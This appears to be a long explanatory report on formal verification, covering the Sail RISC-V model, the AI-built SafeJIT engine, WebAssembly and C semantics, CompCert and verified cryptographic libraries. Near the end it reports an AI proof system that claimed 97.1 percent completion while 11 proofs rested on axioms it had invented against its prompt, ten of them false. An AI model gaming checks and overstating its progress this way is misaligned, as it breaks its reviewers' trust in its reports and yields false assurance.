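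Another bug shows the value of an official model. Each entry in a page table has an accessed bit and a dirty bit, which record whether a program has used or changed the page. Hardware can set these bits, or it can interrupt the kernel so that software sets them. According to the RISC-V standard and the Sail model, a machine starts in the software mode, but QEMU starts in the hardware mode to support older software. The xv6 developers had tested only on QEMU, so they never noticed that their kernel didn't switch to the hardware mode. On a chip that follows the standard, xv6 would have received interrupts that it could not handle.

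### SafeJIT and what it took over

JavaScript engines first interpret a program and record which types of values it uses. While the program runs, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates the functions that run most often into machine code, assuming the types will stay the same. It inserts checks that return execution to the interpreter when that assumption fails. If the compiler wrongly omits a check, the code may treat a number as a memory address, and an attacker who controls the web page can exploit that.

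SafeJIT handles a subset of JavaScript with numbers, strings, arrays, objects and functions. It has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. Of the Lean code, 221,000 lines are for RISC-V and 264,000 are for a second version on x86-64, the instruction set of most PCs. Ebner guided the agents for four weeks with about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some form of "please continue".

One early prompt asked an agent to follow the approach of the xv6 project. SafeJIT took over these things directly:

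- the settings with which the xv6 project had configured the official Sail model;
- its modified version of Sail's Lean translation, which turns an instruction into a sequence of events;
- a few pieces of MachCSL, such as the code that sets up the processor's registers at start-up.

SafeJIT runs as an ordinary program on Linux, so it could not use the models of disks and serial ports or the specifications of xv6's system calls. The agents instead wrote a model of a Linux process that covers memory pages and their permissions, the state in which Linux starts a program, and twelve system calls. The two projects used the same instruction set and shared the processor model, but they needed different specifications of everything around the processor.

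### A theorem that barely mentions the program

Without some notation, SafeJIT's theorem is:

for all args, files, σ and c: Init(image, args, files, σ) ∧ Reach(σ, c) ⇒ NotStuck(c)

Here *image* stands for the bytes of the executable. Init holds if σ is a state in which Linux has just started that executable with the arguments *args* and the file system *files*. Reach holds if the process can get from σ to c. NotStuck holds if c has a next step or the program has exited normally. The JavaScript program is one of the files, so the theorem covers every JavaScript program.

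Most of the theorem's guarantee comes from the definition of a step. The process model has a next state only for things that a healthy process may do. For example, the rule for reading memory requires a page that exists and allows reading, so if an instruction reads from an address where the process has no memory, no rule applies and the process is stuck. The process also gets stuck if it executes an illegal instruction, runs code from a page that does not permit it, or passes an invalid pointer to the kernel. If SafeJIT could do any of these things on any input, the theorem would be false.

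The absence of crashes is a generic property, so nobody had to define JavaScript formally. Only the image in the statement is specific to SafeJIT. The definition works for any entry point and program bytes, so the author of another RISC-V program could substitute their own. If that program used other system calls, the author would first have to add them to the model, since an unknown call counts as a crash. In the cost model, *b* is close to zero here, *a* covers such additions, and *S* covers the processor and process models.

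The statement is short, but its proof is long. The xv6 kernel's instructions are fixed before the proof begins, whereas SafeJIT's compiler creates new ones at run time from whatever JavaScript it receives. The agents wrote a copy of the compiler as a Lean function and proved that its output is safe for every well-formed input and every record of observed types. They then proved that the compiler in the executable writes exactly the same instructions as the Lean function, so the Lean copy does not have to be trusted.

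The theorem does not require correct results. An engine that computed 2 + 2 = 5 would satisfy it, and so would one that ran forever or exited at once. To check the results, Ebner ran eleven test programs on the engine in four modes and compared the output with that of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system. A write to the wrong object also does not count as a crash if the process is allowed to modify that memory. The invariants inside the proof exclude such writes, but anyone relying on this has to read the invariants as well as the theorem.

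A theorem about all starting states that satisfy Init would hold trivially if no such state existed. The agents proved that suitable register contents exist, but they did not construct a complete starting state with the program and its arguments in memory.

### Two errors in the process model

The Linux process model is part of the trusted base, and its first version was wrong in two places. After a program writes new instructions to memory, a RISC-V processor may keep executing old ones from its instruction cache until the program has the cache flushed. The Sail model treats the flush instruction as doing nothing and leaves its effect to the memory model. SafeJIT's process model had no instruction cache, so the agents could prove the compiler safe even though its C code ignored whether the flush succeeded, and the engine could have run stale instructions if it failed.

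The second error concerned memory addresses. SafeJIT stores a pointer in the low 48 bits of a 64-bit value and uses the other 16 to mark its type. The process model placed all memory below 2^38, but Linux on some RISC-V machines can assign addresses up to 2^56. The engine would have cut off the top bits of any address longer than 48 bits and accessed the wrong memory.

The agents had made the same wrong assumptions in the program and in the process model, so the proof could not expose them. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to review the claim, and it found both errors in minutes. After the agents corrected the process model, the existing proofs failed, and the agents had to fix the C code. The compiler now discards new code if the flush fails, and the engine rejects addresses of 2^47 or above.

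The xv6 project also had to model the instruction cache, and found that xv6 failed to flush it before running a new program. The shared processor model leaves this cache out, so each project wrote its own rules for it. The xv6 model gives every core a second position in the log of writes, used only for fetching instructions. SafeJIT marks every byte written since the last successful flush and treats an attempt to execute a marked byte as a crash.

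### The fault in the Sail model

The fault that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the official model concerns the accessed and dirty bits, in the mode where the hardware sets them. It needs two cores:

1. Core A reads a valid page-table entry.
2. Core B clears the entry, because the kernel is about to free the page.
3. Core A sets the accessed bit in its old copy and writes the whole entry back, which makes it valid again.

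Correct hardware checks a page-table entry and updates it in one indivisible operation, but the Sail model wrote the entry back without checking. A program could then reach a page that the kernel might already have reassigned. The researchers noticed the fault when they could not prove that the page tables stay consistent. They sent a correction to the model's developers, who agreed that the fault was real.

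The fault was in the Sail source, so the emulator and the definitions for every proof assistant contained it too. RISC-V International had added hardware updating to the model by July 2023, according to RISC-V's *Add Support into the Sail Golden Model* (2023), an issue-tracker entry. The official emulator could not have revealed the problem because it simulates only one core. Anyone who used the model to verify a multicore kernel or hypervisor with hardware updating would have encountered it. SafeJIT would not have, because its process model has one core and no page tables.

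In the xv6 project, the fault blocked a proof about a kernel that was correct on this point. The model allowed something that correct hardware never does, which is the less harmful kind of error. But a chip designer who copied the rule from the model would have built the fault into the hardware.

Adopting the corrected model took 10.9 hours of agent time, partly because other updates came with it. Two smaller changes to the Sail definitions took 1.7 and 0.8 hours. These figures are a first measure of how long it takes to update a large proof when a shared specification changes, and nearly all of that time was machine time.

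### The fault in the Lean translation

In Sail, the expression "A and B" evaluates B only if A is true. The Lean translation evaluated both and then combined the results. This is harmless when B only computes a value, but if B changes a register or can fail, the translated processor can do something the original would not. The 23-line program *short_circuit.sail*, in Debian's source package for the Sail tool, tests this rule. Its condition is "false & test()", where test() always fails, so a correct translation never calls test() and prints "ok".

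An agent discovered the fault while porting the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, and the authors corrected the Sail tool. The fault did not affect the Rocq version of the proof, or the emulator and the Isabelle definitions, which come from other parts of the tool. It put at risk anyone who used the Lean translation, including for Arm and x86, whose models the tool translates in the same way as RISC-V's. SafeJIT uses the Lean translation, but it probably never contained the fault, because Ebner started it on 23 October, twelve days after the xv6 paper reported the correction, and used the xv6 project's version of the translation.

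SafeJIT's agents found another fault in the translator, which left out the parentheses around a multiplication and so made every floating-point register eight bits wide. For x86-64 they used a Sail model that nobody had translated to Lean before, and they hit ten more translator faults. Some of these were bound to be noticed because they produced text that Lean could not read. The faults affecting the evaluation of "and" and the width of the registers were more dangerous, because Lean accepted the resulting definitions and would have checked proofs about an incorrect model of the processor.

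## Formal definitions of programming languages

The xv6 and SafeJIT theorems concern machine code, but programmers mostly work with source code, often without knowing which processor will run it. The source-code counterpart of an instruction set model is a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every construct of a programming language does. It gives a meaning to every program in the language, including programs not yet written, so people have to write and check it only once per language.

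In WebAssembly (Wasm), the compiled-code format that all major browsers run, integer addition wraps around. If a function returns (x + y) / 2 for two signed 32-bit integers, and both are 2,147,483,647, the sum wraps to −2 and the function returns −1. This result follows from the semantics of Wasm, but the semantics can't determine whether it is a mistake, because it contains nothing about averages. Someone still has to write that the function should return the mean, and which way to round it. In the cost model, the semantics is part of *S*, and the requirement about the mean is part of *b*.

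### Signed division in WebAssembly

W3C's *Introduction* (2026), which opens version 3.0 of the core WebAssembly (Wasm) standard, describes Wasm as a virtual instruction set. The standard defines the three phases a program goes through. Decoding turns the binary file into a syntax tree, validation rejects programs whose types do not fit together, and execution runs those that pass.

Wasm instructions take their operands from a stack and put the result back on it. The execution rules rewrite a sequence of instructions one step at a time. In simplified notation, an operation with two operands has these two rules:

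(const i) (const j) op → (const k), if k is in op(i, j)

(const i) (const j) op → trap, if op(i, j) is empty

A trap aborts the program and returns control to the host environment, such as the browser. WebAssembly's *Instructions* gives the two rules once for all such operations. A separate chapter, *Numerics*, defines each operation as a function that returns a set of permitted results. The set usually has one element. It has several where an engine may choose, for example between the bit patterns that represent "not a number", and none where the operation has no result. For signed division of N-bit numbers, the first clause that applies determines the set:

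1. If j = 0, it is empty.
2. If i / j = 2^(N−1), it is empty.
3. Otherwise it contains i / j, rounded towards zero.

The second clause is the overflow case, the smallest number divided by −1. Dividing −7 by 2 therefore gives −3, and both special cases trap. Other languages and machines treat them differently:

| | Division by zero | Smallest number divided by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V | Returns −1 | Returns the smallest number |
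| Wasm | Traps | Traps |
| Dart | Throws an exception | Returns the smallest number |
| Rust | Panics (stops with an error) | Panics |
| C | Undefined | Undefined |

A compiler has to respect the definitions of both its source and target languages. The Dart compiler for Wasm at first translated division directly into the Wasm instruction, so programs trapped where Dart requires a result. Its developers had to add a check for division by −1. Engines can also implement a clear definition incorrectly. In October 2025, contributors to the Wasm engine Wasmtime worked on a fault in an edge case of signed division. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2025), a test for that case would have passed despite the fault, because the test file ran with the compiler's optimisations switched off.

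The core Wasm standard does not define the functions a module uses to interact with its environment. A module can open a file or read a clock only if its host supplies a function for this, and W3C leaves those functions to separate documents for each environment. Verifying a module that uses the network therefore requires a second specification, much as SafeJIT needed a model of Linux. The core standard also does not cover leaks through hardware timing.

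### Machine-checked versions and the flaws they exposed

Browsers run Wasm code from strangers, so its designers wanted a guarantee that covers every valid program. They split it into two theorems about program states:

- *Preservation.* If a state has type t and takes a step, the new state also has type t.
- *Progress.* If a state has a type, then it has finished, it has trapped, or it can take another step.

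Applying the two theorems repeatedly from the start of a program shows that a valid program never reaches a state where the rules provide no next step. The theorems cover every program that passes validation, while SafeJIT's theorem, which has a similar form, covers one executable.

The designers published the claims with a draft semantics in 2017, but nobody had proved them. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, translated the draft into Isabelle and set out to do so. The translated definitions took about 700 lines, out of about 11,000 for the whole project. The attempt exposed several flaws, of which these were the most significant:

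- *Traps.* A trap inside nested blocks could not always travel outwards, so a program that should have aborted got stuck instead.
- *Return.* The typing rules accepted a return instruction outside any function. Watt modelled several possible corrections before the designers settled on one.
- *Host functions.* The conditions on functions supplied by the host were too weak. A host function could obey them and still crash a well-typed program, and the designers rewrote that part of the draft.

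They corrected all three before the first official version came out in 2019.

Type soundness does little to constrain arithmetic. If the division rule rounded down instead of towards zero, the result would still be an integer of the right size, and both theorems would still hold. Watt's proofs left the arithmetic unspecified and held for any implementation of it. Finding such errors requires tests and comparison with the text.

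In *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, Watt, Rao and colleagues brought the Isabelle version up to the official standard and wrote a second version in Rocq. The interpreter they derived from the Isabelle version passed all of the roughly 17,810 official tests, though it still relied on unverified code for arithmetic. For the Rocq version, they reused part of the specification of CompCert, the verified C compiler. They took integers and floating-point numbers from its libraries and proved lemmas to check that its integer operations match Wasm's.

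The standard's definition of how a module starts up was harder for them to handle because it is circular. The machine's final state depends on the initial values of global variables, and the rules evaluate those values in the final state. That is acceptable in a mathematical definition, but no interpreter can follow it literally. They wrote a procedure that computes the values first, and proved in Isabelle that it agrees with the circular rule. The thesis *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* describes how the Rocq version was later extended to cover Wasm 2.0 and how the work uncovered several more errors in the standard.

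Other researchers have built on these definitions. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) added rules for proving what individual Wasm programs do. The rules took about 10,400 lines of Isabelle, not counting Watt's semantics, which the project reused. Legoupil describes Iris-Wasm, a program logic in Rocq for all of Wasm 1.0.

### SpecTec, one source for the Wasm standard

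For each new Wasm feature, the designers had to write mathematical rules, a prose description, an implementation in the reference interpreter and a set of tests (Breitner, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). The teams working in Isabelle and Rocq then translated the rules by hand. By March 2025 they had covered most of Wasm 2.0, but the designers had already accepted many later features.

SpecTec is a notation and a set of tools that does for Wasm roughly what Sail does for RISC-V. Authors write the formal rules once, in plain text, and the tools generate the typeset formulas, the prose, an interpreter and definitions for Rocq. The prose is the unusual output. It gives step-by-step instructions, such as to take two values off the stack, compute the result, and push it or trap, whereas a formal rule defines which steps are possible. SpecTec converts each rule into a list of such instructions, which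 it prints in English and can also execute.

When the generated interpreter passes a test, that is therefore evidence that the English text is correct too. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports that the interpreter passed every applicable official test. The tool also detected errors that the designers had already corrected and found ten new ones in five proposals that were ready for the next version. The tests exercised only the execution rules, because the interpreter still relied on the older reference interpreter for decoding and validation.

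In March 2025, the Wasm Community Group voted to use SpecTec to produce future editions of the standard (Rossberg, 2025, *SpecTec has been adopted*). The first version the group produced with it was Wasm 3.0, which Rossberg (2025) announced on 17 September 2025. At the time of the vote, the group still wrote the chapter on numeric operations by hand and planned to convert it after version 3.0, so SpecTec did not cover the rule for signed division. Researchers at Imperial College London have used the generated Rocq definitions to prove type soundness for Wasm 1.0 and 2.0, but not yet for version 3.0, which adds garbage collection and exceptions, among other features.

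The maintainers of JavaScript's standard have kept it in prose. The tool ESMeta extracts the algorithms from that prose and runs them, and the maintainers use it in their automatic checks. *P4-SpecTec* (2026) points out that both approaches start from an authoritative text, which many languages lack. It adapts SpecTec to P4, a language for programming network equipment. *SpecTrum* (2026) uses the adapted version to specify the rules by which computers on the Ethereum blockchain reach agreement. Both projects reuse SpecTec's notation and tools, but they had to write the rules themselves.

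### Undefined behaviour and pointers in C

In C, dividing by zero or dividing the smallest number by −1 is undefined behaviour. The standard then places no requirements on the program at all, and not just on the quotient. According to a GNU manual, processors of the i386 family raise a signal in the second case that normally ends the program, whereas a RISC-V processor would carry on. Compilers also take advantage of the freedom. If a program divides by y and afterwards tests whether y is zero, the compiler may delete the test, since a zero would already have made the behaviour undefined. Anyone verifying a C program must therefore prove, for every signed division of N-bit numbers, that

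y ≠ 0 and not (x = −2^(N−1) and y = −1).

The averaging function from above has a similar problem. Its addition overflows, and signed overflow is undefined in C.

The standard is clear about division, but experts disagree about how C treats pointers and memory. The Cerberus project at Cambridge, which is developing a formal semantics for C, surveyed C programmers and compiler writers in 2015 and received 323 responses. One question was what happens when a program reads a variable it has never set. About 43 percent answered that this is undefined behaviour, and 35 percent that it gives an arbitrary but stable value. Most of the others chose something in between. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for C programmers in general, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement among people who work with the language.

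Compilers also depart from the simple view of memory. In *Into the Depths of C* (2016), Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues discuss a program with two neighbouring variables, x = 1 and y = 2. The program computes the address just past x, which happens to be the address of y, and writes 11 there. If a pointer is only a number, y must now be 11. When compiled with GCC, however, the program printed 2 for y, because the compiler had assumed that a pointer derived from x cannot change y. Optimisations like this one depend on a pointer's provenance, which is the object it was derived from.

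The difficult case is a program that converts a pointer into an integer and back. *Exploring C Semantics and Pointer Provenance* (Memarian et al., 2019) compares rival models for this case. In one, integers carry provenance through arithmetic. In another, integers carry no provenance, and the new pointer takes its provenance from whatever object now occupies the address. A variant of the second model allows this only if the program has already exposed the object's address, for instance by converting a pointer to it into an integer. A 2025 ISO technical specification is based on a refinement of that variant, but it is separate from the C standard, and compilers need not follow it.

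A proof about a C program that uses pointers in these ways may hold under one memory model and fail under another. The up-front effort *S* for C therefore includes deciding what the language means. Cerberus handles the disagreement between models by translating C into a small core language and making the memory model replaceable.

### CompCert's theorem

A verified compiler gets more out of a language semantics than any other use, because a single theorem covers every program that the compiler accepts. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in Rocq, is the best-known example. Without some notation, its theorem is:

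for all p, m and t: Compile(p) = OK(m) ∧ Safe(p) ∧ Runs(m, t) ⇒ Runs(p, t)

Here p is a C program and m is the assembly code that the compiler produces from it. The behaviour t consists of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it ends or runs forever. Runs(m, t) holds if m can behave in this way, and Safe(p) holds if p never has undefined behaviour. In other words, the compiled program does only what the semantics of C allows for the source program. C does not fix, for example, which call comes first in f() + g(), so the source may allow several behaviours, of which the compiled code needs to have only one.

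Suppose someone has proved that a source program p is safe and that all its behaviours meet a specification. The compiled assembly code m also meets the specification, because every behaviour of m is a behaviour of p, so m needs no separate proof. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each with its own semantics. Each pass has a proof that the translated program can match the original step by step, and these proofs combine to establish the compiler's correctness theorem.

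The theorem guarantees nothing if the compiler reports an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It also guarantees nothing about a program that divides by zero. It does cover the averaging function, because CompCert's definition of C is stricter than the standard on this point and makes signed addition wrap around. The compiled function must therefore return −1. Watt and colleagues note that CompCert's definition also simplifies some details of C's memory.

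The best early evidence that the theorem matters in practice came from Csmith, a program that generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described it in 2011 in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. The CompCert bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. After the developers fixed them, Csmith found no case in six years of processor time in which CompCert produced wrong code, whereas all the other compilers had bugs in their optimisers. Testing cannot rule out such cases, and the result applies to the 2011 version of CompCert.

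AI agents have since reduced the human work needed for compiler proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had an agent prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. The agent adapted a 5,300-line proof that experts had written over several months for a closely related pass. Its proof took about 7,800 lines and 96 hours, with human guidance but no human proof writing. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a port of CompCert to Lean in six weeks, with several agents working in parallel. In both cases, people had already written the language definitions.

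A compiler proof needs compatible definitions of the source and target languages, and researchers can check that compatibility before anyone writes the compiler. According to a project page hosted by Imperial College London, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the planned translation of concurrent C++ programs into Wasm was unsound because of a problem in Wasm's memory model. The problem is mainly theoretical, because it concerns executions that nobody expects on a real machine.

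### Rust

Rust's type system prevents most memory errors, but low-level libraries need blocks marked *unsafe*, where the compiler no longer guarantees this protection. A programmer who breaks the rules there causes undefined behaviour, as in C. In March 2025 the Rust Project took over a prose specification that Ferrous Systems had written for its safety-certified compiler. By the end of that year, the project had not adopted a formal semantics, and the official reference manual still carried a warning that its list of undefined behaviours was incomplete.

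In *RustBelt* (2018), Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer proved in Rocq that a core language modelled on Rust is safe. They also used a library's types to derive a condition that its unsafe code must meet, and proved that several standard libraries meet it. Developers of other libraries can use the same condition, so it is itself a shared specification.

The main open question for Rust, similar to the one about provenance in C, is which pointers may refer to the same memory and which accesses through them are allowed. Jung and colleagues proposed a set of rules called Stacked Borrows, but it forbade some code that programmers commonly write. Villani, Hostert, Dreyer and Jung published an alternative, *Tree Borrows*, in 2025. It rejected 54 percent fewer test cases than Stacked Borrows on the tests of 30,000 widely used Rust packages, and it still permits the most important optimisations.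 The choice of semantics thus depends partly on how programmers already write code.

### Intermediate verification languages

Many program verifiers translate the source program into an intermediate verification language, a small language designed for proofs, and a shared tool then verifies the translated program. Boogie, from Microsoft Research, is an influential example, and verifiers for Dafny, Spec# and C have used it. Verifiers for Rust, Go and Python use Viper in the same way, and CSLib includes a language of this kind called Boole.

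With signed 32-bit division in C, the translation looks roughly like this:

assert y ≠ 0

assert not (x = −2^31 and y = −1)

q := quotient(x, y)

The shared tool turns the translated program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver such as Z3. If the solver cannot prove an assertion, the tool reports a possible error at the assertion's line. A new source language needs only a translator, because the tool already handles loops, procedure calls and solver queries.

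Each source language still needs its own translator, because the translator encodes the meaning of that language. For example, Boogie's built-in division keeps the remainder from being negative, so −7 divided by 2 is −4, whereas C and Wasm give −3. A translator that used Boogie's operator for C division would let people prove false statements about C programs that divide negative numbers. Most such translators are unverified and belong to the trusted base. In 2024, Parthasarathy and colleagues showed one way to reduce that trust, with a tool that translates Viper to Boogie and produces an Isabelle proof that the particular translation is correct.

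### Verifying binaries directly

The proofs about xv6 and SafeJIT started from executables and needed no semantics of C. A machine instruction has a definite effect even where the behavior of the C source is undefined, and the effects of a compiler bug would appear in the executable. If agents can produce such proofs with little effort, formal definitions of programming languages might seem unnecessary.

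That is largely true for xv6, whose requirements concern bytes on a console and can be stated without C. But the proof holds only for one compiled binary. Compiling with a new compiler version or for a different processor produces a different binary, which needs a new proof, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every recompilation. Agents can write the new proof, so this takes mostly machine time.

Ebner argues that verifying binaries does not make compiler verification obsolete, because a just-in-time compiler is a compiler inside the binary. Most of the effort on SafeJIT went into showing that the code it generates is safe for every input, and its theorem covers only safety. To state that the engine also computes correct results, the theorem would have to include a formal definition of JavaScript, which people would need to read and trust. A correctness theorem for any other interpreter, compiler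 or browser engine would likewise have to define the language that the program processes.

Direct verification also requires a binary. A developer distributes a Wasm module without knowing which processors will run it, and each browser produces the machine code when the module arrives. Until then, the developer can prove things about the module only against the definition of Wasm.

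## Cryptographic primitives

Cryptographic primitives are the basic operations, such as ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes, from which engineers build secure protocols. Unlike a definition of C or WebAssembly, a public standard for a primitive specifies what a program should compute. It specifies every bit of the output, because two computers can exchange messages only if both compute the same function. Each function still needs many implementations, because nearly every network connection uses these routines and programmers rewrite them for speed on each kind of processor.

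In the cost model, this makes n large and b close to zero. The specification is also short. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give line counts for Rust code, some of it experimental, that they verified for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows:

| Primitive | Text of the standard | Specification in Lean | Rust code | Proofs |
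|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| AES and AES-GCM (encryption) | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-KEM (key agreement) | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |

As in the xv6 project, people have to review only the specification, the definitions behind it and the theorem statements.

### Multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19

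Curve25519 is an elliptic curve that many programs use to agree on secret keys. Its arithmetic is modulo the prime p = 2^255 − 19, and the specification of multiplication takes one line:

mul(a, b) = a·b mod p.

Fast code avoids dividing by p. A smaller prime of the same form, 29 = 2^5 − 3, shows how. Modulo 29, the number 32 is the same as 3, so the code can replace every 32 by 3:

13·11 = 143 = 4·32 + 15, which becomes 4·3 + 15 = 27.

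Finding the 4 and the 15 takes no division, because they are the bits above and below a fixed position. One replacement is not always enough:

28·28 = 784 = 24·32 + 16, which becomes 24·3 + 16 = 88 = 2·32 + 24, which becomes 2·3 + 24 = 30.

The result fits in five bits but is still larger than 28, so the code has to subtract 29 once more to get 1.

For Curve25519, the code replaces 2^255 by 19. A 255-bit number does not fit in a 64-bit register, so a common version splits it into five pieces of 51 bits:

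a = a0 + 2^51·a1 + 2^102·a2 + 2^153·a3 + 2^204·a4.

The product of a4 and b1 has weight 2^204 · 2^51 = 2^255, so the code adds 19·a4·b1 to the lowest piece. After it adds up all 25 products, the pieces are too large, so it carries the excess from each into the next.

Mistakes in the carries or the final subtraction may affect very few inputs. Only 19 of the numbers that fit in 255 bits are p or larger, so random tests would almost never reveal a missing final subtraction, whereas a proof has to cover those 19 as well.

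### HACL* and Fiat-Cryptography

The developers of the HACL* library write one mathematical specification for each algorithm in the verification language F*. They write several optimised versions in a low-level part of the same language and prove that each meets the specification. A compiler translates the result to C, and some versions are in assembly. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) describes the first release, which had four primitives, including Curve25519.

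HACL* has since grown to 245,000 lines of F*, from which the tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly (Bhargavan 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). Firefox and Linux use parts of it. Bhargavan's conference talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* (2025) also lists Python and the WireGuard network software as users, and gives the team's size as three researchers and four doctoral students.

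Each optimised version in HACL* needs a proof. Fiat-Cryptography, a Rocq project, goes further for modular arithmetic and proves a general theorem about all moduli of a given form. The replacement trick works for any k and c:

hi·2^k + lo = hi·c + lo (mod 2^k − c).

Setting k = 5 and c = 3 gives the example modulo 29, and setting k = 255 and c = 19 gives the arithmetic for Curve25519. An engineer supplies a prime and a word size, and Fiat-Cryptography fills in the numbers and simplifies the general algorithm into straight-line code. The theorem already covers this code, so a new prime needs hardly any new proof. The tool can output C, Rust or Go, and Google uses the C code in BoringSSL. Fiat-Cryptography covers only the arithmetic, so someone else has to write and verify the rest of a signature scheme.

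Generated code has a practical drawback. Ho and colleagues report that engineers distrust it, because they doubt that their own teams could maintain it.

### s2n-bignum

Amazon's s2n-bignum library contains hand-optimised assembly for Arm and x86-64 processors. Its proofs are written in the proof assistant HOL Light and are about the machine code, as in the xv6 project. A typical theorem states that if two places in memory hold a and b when the routine starts, then a third holds a·b mod p when it ends, and nothing else of importance has changed. The trusted base includes the project's own models of the two instruction sets.

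In s2n-bignum, the Arm and x86-64 versions of a routine share one mathematical specification, and the proofs for all routines on a given processor use the same model of that processor. AWS-LC, which handles trillions of cryptographic operations a day at Amazon, includes this code. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) tests whether language models can prove the same theorems without seeing the original proofs.

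### Cryptol and hacspec

Cryptol, a language from Galois, is used to write cryptographic algorithms in an executable form close to the published standard. Its companion tool SAW executes a C or Java program symbolically to build a formula for the output in terms of the input, then uses solvers to check whether it always equals the Cryptol formula. This suits cryptography because most primitives have a fixed limit on how long their loops run, as *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) points out. Researchers have checked C and Java implementations against Cryptol references in this way.

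The other main language of this kind, hacspec, resembles Rust, so programmers can read it without learning a new notation. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the French institute Inria and the company Cryspen developed hacspec. They also built hax, which translates Rust programs for proof tools. Crux accepts specifications in either language.

### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published standards for two algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. Both were new, so every major library needed new code at about the same time.

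Apple wrote its version in portable C and Arm assembly for corecrypto, the library in more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple describes a chain of four steps:

1. Engineers write a Cryptol model of the C code, and SAW checks that the two agree.
2. A translator turns the Cryptol model into Isabelle definitions.
3. Engineers translate the NIST standard into Isabelle by hand and prove that the model matches it, in more than 50,000 proof steps.
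4. They prove each assembly routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

Here, Cryptol describes the code, and the Isabelle text is the specification. The work revealed that an early ML-DSA version lacked a step, which could have caused wrong output for rare inputs. SAW could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple used conventional tests for that part.

Amazon's code has two levels of assurance. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 63 HOL Light correctness proofs for the assembly routines. For the C code around them, 384 automatic proofs establish memory and type safety, which are generic properties, but do not show that the code computes ML-KEM.

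Microsoft's SHA-3 specification follows the standard almost line by line, and people tested it against official examples. Besides writing the specification, the main human work is fitting it to SymCrypt's interface (*a* in the cost model). The standard defines the hash of a complete message, but a program may supply the message in pieces, so the theorem has to state that, for example, supplying "ab" and then "c" gives the hash of "abc".

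This part contained a fault. SHA-3 produces output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program asked for 5 bytes and then for 11, the second call wrote the 3 leftover bytes, then started again at position 0 and overwrote them with the next block. The last 3 positions received no output. The proof could not succeed, and an agent drafted the bug report and a one-line correction. SymCrypt's own developers also found the fault by comparing implementations.

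Apple, Microsoft and Cryspen each wrote their own formal version of the ML-KEM standard, in Isabelle, Lean and F* respectively. Arm's instruction set was in a similar situation before Sail, but a 308-line specification takes little work to write again. Each version still has to be checked separately against the standard.

### Proofs written by AI

Ho and colleagues began without AI and spent about six months verifying one layer of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication. Verifying another algorithm with AI agents now takes about a week of agent time, including writing the code, and a few days of human review. The agents have written about 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust.

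One proof showed that a loop in ML-KEM always ends. ML-KEM needs random numbers below 3329, so the loop takes 12-bit numbers from a SHA-3 output stream and discards those that are too large. The standard sets no obvious limit on how long this can take. The core of SHA-3 is a permutation of a finite set of states, so the stream eventually repeats and passes through its starting state, which contains 43 groups of three zero bytes. Zero is an acceptable number, so after enough repetitions the loop collects enough numbers to finish. Two researchers had already published this argument, and an agent formalised it in under an hour. The team then generalised the theorem for three loops in ML-DSA.

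At Amazon, Kostic and Chapman's team had written all the ML-KEM assembly proofs by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code, its proof and the ML-DSA code, and asked for the ML-DSA proof. The model wrote a draft, and a person corrected it. The proofs for the number-theoretic transform and its inverse took two weeks, and the proof for the sampling routine took one week. The ML-KEM sampling routine had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code.

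*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI system on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses and that three people had already verified in five months. People gave the system the contracts of the public functions, a trusted library of definitions and axioms, and the order in which to prove things. The system wrote new internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, though the two efforts are not directly comparable because people had supplied the proof order. For chacha20, a cipher library that nobody had verified, people wrote the specification and the system finished the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14.

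An earlier version of the system reported 97.1 percent of the work complete. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but an audit then found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. One stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. The later version checks for new axioms automatically and rejects any change to the given contracts.

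Philipp's agents proved full correctness only for the hash functions, AES and X25519, the key exchange on Curve25519. For the post-quantum algorithms, they proved only the absence of run-time errors. In FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, the agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. As with the swapped fields in the SSH code, no specification covered the packing, so the proofs missed the error, and test examples for the larger versions revealed it.

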